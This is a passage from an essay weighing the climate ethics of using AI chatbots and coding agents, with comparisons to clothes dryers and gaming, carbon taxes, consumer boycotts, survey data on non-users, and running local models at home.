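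Chappell would prefer a carbon tax, which would add the harm to the price, so that buyers would only have to decide whether a thing was worth paying for. Without one, Chappell suggests imagining that electricity costs 50% more and asking whether a given use would still be worthwhile. Chappell got the 50% figure by asking two AI models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to estimate how much a full carbon tax would raise electricity prices.

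It holds up fairly well for households. If a household pays 17 cents per kWh, a tax of 6.5 cents to cover the harm raises the price by 38%. A large data centre may pay as little as 6 cents, so the same tax would more than double its electricity price. But electricity is a small part of the price of AI. Couch's coding agents used about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's list prices, and the harm from 75 Wh is half a cent. Almost anyone willing to pay $1 for an agent's work would also pay $1.005.

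The price test is less informative when the user does not pay. Free chatbots have no price to raise, though users can easily ask whether a year of answers is worth 37 cents. An employee whose company pays for the agents may never see what they cost. Hausfather contrasts setting five agents to work on a hard research problem with using them to settle a bar bet. The price test distinguishes these cases only if somebody asks whether the bet is worth the money.

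Another popular test is to ask "What if everyone did that?" Chappell writes that the test, applied carelessly, would forbid every career outside farming and food, because if everyone became a violinist, everyone would starve. It is better to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to choose a career by considering pay and what they like doing. For AI, Chappell would ask whether decent uses would do more good than harm if everyone adopted them, without counting companies' marketing and students' cheating against them.

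Chappell thinks the answer is surely yes. The table supports this for chat if only climate effects count, but the test's result depends a lot on how people define the categories. "Decent uses of AI" already excludes the uses most likely to fail the test. A category such as "coding agents running all day" makes AI look worse, and judging it would require knowing what the agents produced.

Worrying about small harms can also take attention away from larger ones. Citing Broome, Chappell suggests that giving ten cents to one of the most effective charities may do more good for people than cutting a tonne of emissions. Hiller reaches a similar conclusion from Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give to famine relief. Hiller writes that, for someone who judges acts only by their consequences, the duty to give far outweighs the duty to skip a drive. A person can do both, but spending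 an hour worrying about a few prompts is probably a poor use of time.

### Personal footprints and public policy

Some critics of AI object to adding up personal footprints, arguing that it shifts attention from companies and governments, which decide how to generate electricity, to individuals, who have little control over it.

People who defend individual AI use often place the responsibility on regulators and companies. In Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), Matthew Roling, who runs a climate centre at Northwestern University's business school, says that regulators should set standards for data centres' efficiency, water use and location, and that companies should disclose much more. Roling concludes that occasional use is a minor part of a person's footprint, even with a figure of 5 g of carbon dioxide per query, which is nearly 50 times the 0.11 g in the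 table.

The expected savings are also a reason to favour policy over personal restraint. Hausfather would save about $35 a year by halving his agent use, whereas a switch by his provider to largely clean power would save about $64 and also reduce every other customer's emissions. The Climate Brink says restraint by the small group of heavy users is "not going to bend any curves", and that the choice between gas turbines and clean power will matter far more.

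Policy matters more than personal use, but that does not make personal use irrelevant. Broome holds that people have private duties about their own emissions and public duties to take political action. Attention to personal footprints is a harmful distraction only if people who cut their own use then do less to support better policy. That may happen, but some people who change their habits also become more politically active, so the claim that footprints are a distraction needs evidence about behaviour.

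The argument that one drive makes no difference also counts against Sinnott-Armstrong's advice to press governments to act. One vote or letter is about as unlikely to determine whether a climate law passes as one drive is to determine whether a flood happens. The usual reason to vote anyway is that a small chance of a very large effect can be worth the effort. Someone who accepts that reason can hardly dismiss the expected harm of a drive, though they may still think political work is the better use of their time.

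Broome argues that carbon taxes fail because powerful interests oppose them, and that governments should fully compensate anyone who would lose out, including fossil fuel companies' owners and workers.

### Supporting an industry by using its products

Another objection is that using a product supports the company behind it in ways that the energy figure for a prompt doesn't include. A subscription helps pay for new data centres, and a free user adds to the user count that the company shows investors.

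A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. If all of that paid for computing at list price, at 75 to 93 Wh per dollar, the computing would use very roughly 18 to 22 kWh and cause $1.20 to $1.40 of expected harm. That is three to four times the harm from fifty answers a day over a year, but less than the harm from two weeks of clothes drying.

The true figure could be higher. List prices include salaries and other costs, so a dollar spent directly on servers and electricity would use more energy. Companies also build ahead of their revenue with investors' money, and nobody knows how much of that investment depends on one more subscriber.

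Chappell doubts that a boycott by careful users would help. If academics stopped using chatbots, companies would still use AI for marketing and administration, so the boycott would reduce the good uses without reducing the bad ones. Chappell draws on the philosopher Donald Regan, who argued that a plan should be judged by what the people willing to cooperate can achieve, given what everyone else will do.

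However, the argument comes close to counting a small effect as zero. Each lost customer slightly lowers the demand a company expects, and by Kagan's reasoning even a small chance of cancelling a large server order matters. The argument does show that a boycott also has a downside, since the people who join it give up uses that may be worth far more than the harm they prevent.

Chappell thinks the best case for a boycott is that it might change what society finds acceptable. That would have a much larger effect than the lost subscriptions, but how likely it is to succeed is an empirical question. Chappell asks activists to estimate whether the attempt is likely to do more good than harm, and more good than anything else they could do with the same effort.

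Large customers can put pressure on suppliers without giving up the product. When companies began renting servers over the internet, Roling worked with a video-game producer who considered the carbon intensity of server farms in choosing a supplier. A company that spends heavily on AI could do the same. It would need to know how each supplier gets its electricity, but Anthropic, for one, does not disclose where its data centres are or what power they use.

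## Whether AI's energy use deserves criticism that other devices escape

Getting fifty chatbot answers a day for a year does slightly less expected climate harm than three days of clothes drying in a typical American household. Yet many people feel guilty about the answers and not about the drying. *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* (Willison, 2025) quotes the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, who thinks many people also judge others for using ChatGPT. Several writers consider these attitudes inconsistent.

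### The consistency argument

Andy Masley has made the case at greatest length. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he assumes 0.3 Wh per prompt and equates it to using a games console for six seconds or a microwave for one. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, he adds that nobody worries about such small amounts of energy in any other situation, and compares careful chatbot use to ending a shower a tenth of a second early.

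Some of the comparisons are rough. Masley equates 1,000 prompts to six minutes of clothes drying in one place and three in another, but a dryer that averages 1,800 W takes ten minutes to use as much energy as the prompts. Both figures therefore understate the prompts' energy use relative to such a dryer, though ten minutes of drying is still very little for 1,000 prompts.

Cal Innes, who advises British universities on digital sustainability, makes a milder version of the argument in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact* (2025). Innes asks whether it is fair to single out staff who use AI to cope with their workload when hardly anyone questions YouTube videos or webcams in online meetings. Innes denies that this is "whataboutism" and accepts that individual use matters in proportion to its size.

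The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two activities that use the same amount of energy deserve the same criticism for it.
2. Ordinary AI use needs no more energy than ordinary gaming or clothes drying.
3. The people who criticise AI accept gaming and clothes drying.
4. So energy use gives them no reason to single out AI.

The conclusion that critics treat AI and other devices unequally doesn't imply that AI use is harmless, because a critic could become consistent by objecting to dryers as well. Masley's stronger claim, that the climate gives people no reason to limit their chatbot use, also depends on a prompt doing very little harm.

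### Waste and value

The first premise leaves out what the energy is for. In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, the philosopher Boyd (2026) imagines a product called the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water every day to spin a wheel. The wheel drives nothing, and its only benefit is that some people enjoy watching it. Boyd thinks the machine wastes water whether it uses one gallon a day or a thousand. Pointing out that other industries use far more is therefore no defence.

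The same reasoning applies to electricity. An oven uses the same energy whether it is cooking dinner or has been left on empty, but only leaving it on empty deserves criticism. The first premise is therefore false as it stands. To be true, it would have to compare activities that are equal in value as well as in energy use, and people disagree about the value of AI. For example, a writer at the newsletter Interrupted Thoughts disputes the value that Masley sees in data centres, but not Masley's numbers.

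However, The Water Waster does not distinguish AI from gaming, because a games console also uses electricity to produce something that people enjoy watching. The console is as wasteful as the wheel if enjoyment doesn't count, and the wheel is not a pure waste if it does. Boyd doesn't claim that AI is just like the machine, and concedes that golf is a harder comparison for AI's critics than clothing, because people need clothes but not golf.

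Masley argues that people shouldn't worry even if AI is completely useless, because the waste is so small. A ten-litre cooking pot holds enough water for 5,000 prompts, and nobody uses a dropper to remove water the meal doesn't need. This is persuasive for one person's chats, since fifty worthless answers a day would cause only about 37 cents of expected climate harm a year. Boyd could agree that the waste is small and still call it waste, but that leaves only a weak complaint against the person chatting.

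In *Toward environmental liberalism*, Masley also objects to building disputed values into environmental arguments. The example is an imaginary group of Catholic environmentalists who want to close mosques, synagogues and Protestant churches because they consider any emissions from a false religion pure waste. Masley argues that climate rules should be acceptable to people with very different values. A carbon tax meets this condition, and so does a limit on each person's emissions, since people who love AI could use it and people who hate it could use their allowance for something else.

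Masley considers factory farming a moral disaster, but accepts that the rule also restricts arguments against it. Masley thinks it would be wrong to describe a chicken sandwich as worse for the climate because the chicken suffered. Saying that nobody "needs" AI doesn't justify singling it out either, since most of what people in rich countries do goes beyond their needs.

This is a good argument against banning AI as a waste of energy. It is weaker against critics who only want to persuade people, because telling a friend that something wastes electricity doesn't take away anyone's freedom. The argument also relies on a hypothetical limit on each person's emissions, so it can't settle disputes about what people should cut today.

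Critics can sometimes identify waste without imposing their own values. If an AI agent works all night and the user throws the result away unread, the user has wasted energy by their own standards. Masley also accepts that people shouldn't use AI where something else gives the same result with less energy, but thinks AI usually passes this test. An AI image takes about 0.3 to 1 Wh, which a 50 W laptop uses in 20 to 70 seconds, and finding or drawing a suitable picture would normally take longer. A clothes dryer often fails the test, because a washing line dries clothes without electricity.

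People are also poor judges of what others get from a technology. *Universalizability Done Right* warns that it is dangerously easy to demand that others give up something you don't value yourself. According to Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 51% of American adults never use chatbots, and 60% of those non-users cite lack of interest as a major reason. These uninterested non-users would lose nothing if everyone else stopped using chatbots. Enthusiasts have the opposite bias, so neither group's opinion settles how much AI is worth.

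### Agents and totals

The second premise holds for chat but not for the heaviest use of coding agents. Twenty chat prompts in an hour use about a 45th of the energy of an hour of a demanding PlayStation 5 game, or about a sixth if the screens' energy is included. Hausfather's coding agents, however, would use about 40% more electricity in a year than a typical American household's dryer.

Masley's argument is explicitly about chatbots, and part of it depends on how fast people read. Masley calculates that 1,000 answers of 100 words would add 1% to an average American's daily emissions and take six and a half hours to read. Someone who reads every answer can therefore hardly use enough energy to matter. Masley guesses that "deep research", in which a chatbot spends several minutes searching and writing a long report, uses 30 Wh per report, but each report can take half an hour to read.

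Reading time does not limit agents in this way, because nobody reads most of the text they process. Hausfather typed only about 20 prompts a day, no more than many people send to a chatbot, but those prompts used an average of 3.0 kWh a day. The consistency argument is still useful here, because anyone who accepts the use of a clothes dryer needs a further reason to condemn the agents, such as a belief that their work is worth less than dry clothes.

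Critics often cite the electricity use of the whole industry instead. In *AI and the environment*, Masley recommends comparing industries with other industries, and a person's AI use with the rest of that person's footprint. AI looks worse in the industry comparison. AI-focused data centres in the United States used roughly as much electricity in 2025 as the country's clothes dryers, and AI-focused data centres worldwide probably caused more emissions than playing video games did.

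### Whether critics accept gaming and drying

The third premise is about the critics, and it is not true of all of them. Boyd points out that the environmental damage from fast fashion is well documented. California's energy commission paid for a large study of gaming's electricity use. Owners of dryers rarely face personal blame, but the US government sets minimum efficiency standards for the machines, and campaigners want those standards tightened.

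Still, Americans seem more worried about AI than about some much older sources of emissions. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports a poll of 3,154 adults, in which 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact. The figure was 29% each for cryptocurrency and meat production, and 23% for air travel.

Individuals' emissions don't easily justify that order. By Hunner's rough figures, one flight from San Diego to Chicago causes as much carbon dioxide as about 570 days of Couch's coding. But the poll was about industries, so people may have been thinking of AI's growth or data centres near their homes. It didn't cover games or dryers.

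Some critics are surely inconsistent, but they can still be right, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. Boyd explains that hypocrisy affects a person's standing to criticise others, not whether the thing they criticise is wrong. Inconsistent critics don't always lose that standing, either. Nearly everything people buy does some environmental harm, so if only the blameless could object to waste, nobody could. In Boyd's example, someone who has just bought new jeans can still criticise a person for leaving a tap running.

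Someone who objects to an AI answer that uses 0.3 Wh but not to hours of gaming probably has a main objection other than energy. A better estimate of the energy is therefore unlikely to change their mind.

### How often people give the environment as a reason

Survey answers differ greatly depending on how the question is asked. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) describes a survey by the company Inflection AI of about 100 American adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week. When asked to explain why in their own words, most said they had no use for one, and only about 7% mentioned the environment. When the same people then saw a list of 25 possible reasons, 62% ticked environmental impact, more than any other reason.

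Kaye thinks the concern is genuine but is also a respectable way to express a broader distrust of AI companies. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people agree with plausible reasons on a list even if those reasons had little effect on their behavior. Participants ticked 6.2 reasons each on average. The sample was small, and an AI company has an interest in the result.

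Other surveys of people who avoid AI give figures closer to the 7% than to the 62%:

- In Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* (2025), 12% of 517 non-users cited environmental impacts, compared with 53% who didn't need AI and 38% who didn't trust it.
- O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, analysed written answers from 210 scientists who did not regularly use AI for programming. Forty-five gave ethical reasons, and 25 of the 210 (12%) mentioned the environment.

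Concern may be growing among students. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 23% of British undergraduates said the environmental impact made them less likely to use AI for their studies, up from 15% a year earlier. But 95% of the students used AI in some way, so most of those concerned did not avoid it altogether. In another British survey, by the education charity Advance HE, more than half of students said ethical and environmental threats discouraged them, though that figure doesn't separate the environment from other ethical concerns.

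### Differences between AI and other devices

A critic can accept that a prompt uses little energy and still think AI differs from a console or dryer in some other way.

Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the energy used by dryers changes slowly. Streaming also grew quickly, though network operators carried much more data with little extra energy. A kilowatt-hour used for a new activity causes no more emissions than one used for an old activity on the same grid. Masley argues that treating data centres as special because they are new makes larger, older sources of pollution seem normal.

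Growth is nevertheless a good reason for governments to pay attention to AI, because officials can still influence where the new data centres go and how they get their power. The added electricity can also be dirtier than average. Masley acknowledges that utilities in several states, including Georgia, Kansas and Virginia, have delayed closing fossil-fuel plants or proposed new gas plants as demand grows.

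**AI that nobody asked for.** Bowman complains in *Against Vibes Part 2* that companies force AI into web search, customer service and programming jobs. A dryer runs only when someone starts it. Unrequested AI is more like a streaming service that automatically plays the next episode, or a console that draws power in rest mode, although the PlayStation 5 draws only 0.3 W by default.

Masley's appeal to people's own values doesn't justify an AI summary that someone scrolls past, because that person gets nothing from it. These summaries probably use little energy, since even answering every internet search in the world with AI, at 1 Wh per answer, would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity. It is fair to criticise companies for generating summaries that people don't use, but that is no reason to blame people who choose to use a chatbot.

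**Burdens on neighbours.** A large AI site adds far more electricity demand in one place than other devices do, though streaming also uses data centres, and consoles and dryers also cause pollution at power stations. Masley compares a data centre to a stadium, which strains the local grid more than a coffee shop because it serves far more people at once. Putting the computers in one building also saves energy overall.

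That saving doesn't help people who live near the data centers. Residents near xAI's gas turbines in Memphis were exposed to the pollution whether or not they used its chatbot. Local pollution is one of the strongest criticisms of AI, but it applies to particular sites and operators, and a person who sends a prompt usually can't tell which site will process it.

Mining for hardware is a problem AI shares with other digital technology. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) links the extraction of metals such as cobalt and nickel to polluted soil and water in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Philippines, but he notes that other digital technology uses much of the same hardware.

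Doubts about AI's value don't justify treating all AI use as worse than all gaming, because people disagree as much about the value of games as about the value of chatbots. Almost everyone agrees that dry clothes are useful, but many households could dry them on a line instead of in a machine. Doubtful value can justify criticism of a particular use, such as running an AI agent whose work nobody reads.

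Secrecy about energy use is a fairer criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic than of companies that make consoles or dryers. Sony publishes measurements for its consoles, and dryers have an official test, but OpenAI has given only one unexplained average and Anthropic has given no figure. Streaming is more like AI in this respect, since outside estimates for an hour of Netflix have also varied widely.

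Secrecy makes public debate worse, though it doesn't show that the true figure is high, and Google's turned out to be low. In July 2025 Innes still cited 3 Wh per query, nearly nine times the figure OpenAI's chief executive had published the month before. The lack of data is more serious for agents, because the top of Hausfather's range is nearly five times the bottom. Users who want to compare an agent with a dryer have good reason to demand better figures.

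### Criticising the industry

Some philosophers think comparisons between devices miss most of what matters. Aimee van Wynsberghe is a leading advocate of "sustainable AI". In *Artificial intelligence power and sustainability*, she and Hasselbalch distinguish between using AI to help the environment and making AI itself sustainable. The second goal covers AI's physical infrastructure and its effects on people and the planet.

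According to the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, van Wynsberghe and Henrik Skaug Sætra reject "isolationist" analysis, which treats an AI model as a separate object for engineers to optimise. They favour a "structural" analysis of its place in society. *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, by Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe, similarly calls for an approach that goes beyond avoiding harm.

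Structural analysis can support criticism of AI companies even if each prompt uses very little energy, but it should apply to other industries too. For example, making games hardware causes more emissions than playing the games does, and a comparison of power draw during play leaves out the manufacturing emissions.

Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, also separates the technology from the industry. He rejects what he calls the "resource argument" because electricity is not harmful in itself and its climate effect depends on how it was generated. He asks whether models would become ethical if they became more efficient. A critic could answer yes, as far as energy is concerned, just as clean electricity removes one objection to driving.

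Bowman does accept a "power argument", which holds that people should avoid giving AI companies more power because the companies are gaining it over workers and communities and using it to cause harm. But he doubts that an ordinary subscription adds to their power, because investors rather than customers pay for most of the industry. He thinks the industry would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it. That is hard to believe, because investors are paying for data centres in the expectation of customers.

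De Fine Licht asks whether a single university has strong moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. He considers two kinds of argument for a ban: that the university's decision makes a difference, and that the university should not take part in a harmful system even if its decision makes no difference.

He rejects the first because developers train general models for everyone, so one university's ban would hardly affect training, and its students' use of AI takes very little energy. Treating the effect on training as practically zero is too hasty, since a small chance of influencing a large decision still counts. But his reasoning does show that the climate benefit of a ban would be small compared with any serious loss to students' education.

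In reply to the second argument, he says that a university that refused to take part in anything connected to environmental harm or exploitation would have to give up much of its other work. This defeats an absolute rule, but a university could still weigh each use and, for instance, permit chatbots while discouraging needless video generation. De Fine Licht also thinks universities could influence AI companies by acting together.

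### A local model on a gaming computer

Running a language model at home removes several of these differences. Suppose someone bought a computer with an RTX 4060 Ti to play games and then uses it to run qwen2.5:7b. The graphics card draws about a fifth less power than it does in games, and the electricity comes from the same grid.

The model runs on its owner's computer, so it adds no burden on a data centre's neighbours. The owner chose to install it and can measure the computer's electricity use with a cheap plug-in meter. Anyone who accepts an evening of gaming on the same computer has no reason to object to the electricity the model uses. They can still doubt that its answers are worth having, just as others could doubt the value of the game.

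Training is the main difference that remains, because it took place in a data centre. De Fine Licht gives 50 GWh for training GPT-4, which he equates to a year's electricity for 2,000 American households. At 29 kWh a day it would supply about 4,700. A model small enough for a gaming card would normally need far less, but even 50 GWh shared among a million users is

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000\ \text{kWh}}{1{,}000{,}000} = 50\ \text{kWh}$$

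each, as much as the card uses in about 330 hours of gaming. With ten million users it would be 33 hours. Nobody knows how many people use a given local model, and developers sometimes train small models on the output of larger ones, whose training could also count. Games have a similar hidden cost, since studios use energy to develop them.

It is also unclear how much one more user affects training. The model already exists, and a free download brings its developer no direct income. Popular free models may still encourage companies to train new ones.

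Bowman is sceptical that generative AI gives ordinary people more power, partly because he thinks the only useful models belong to the AI industry. He accepts that this might change if models could run on cheap devices that everyone owned. Models with around 30 billion parameters already run on a single gaming graphics card, which is not cheap but is an ordinary consumer product. The card's owner still depends on a company to make the model, but can then run it without the company's involvement.

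However, moving AI out of the data centre can increase its energy use. By the earlier estimate, the gaming card uses about nine times as much energy per token as a busy server running a model of similar size, even with the server's cooling included. Someone who objects to AI's electricity use should therefore prefer the data centre when the model is the same. The home computer is the better choice for someone who objects to secrecy, pollution near data centres or the power of AI companies.
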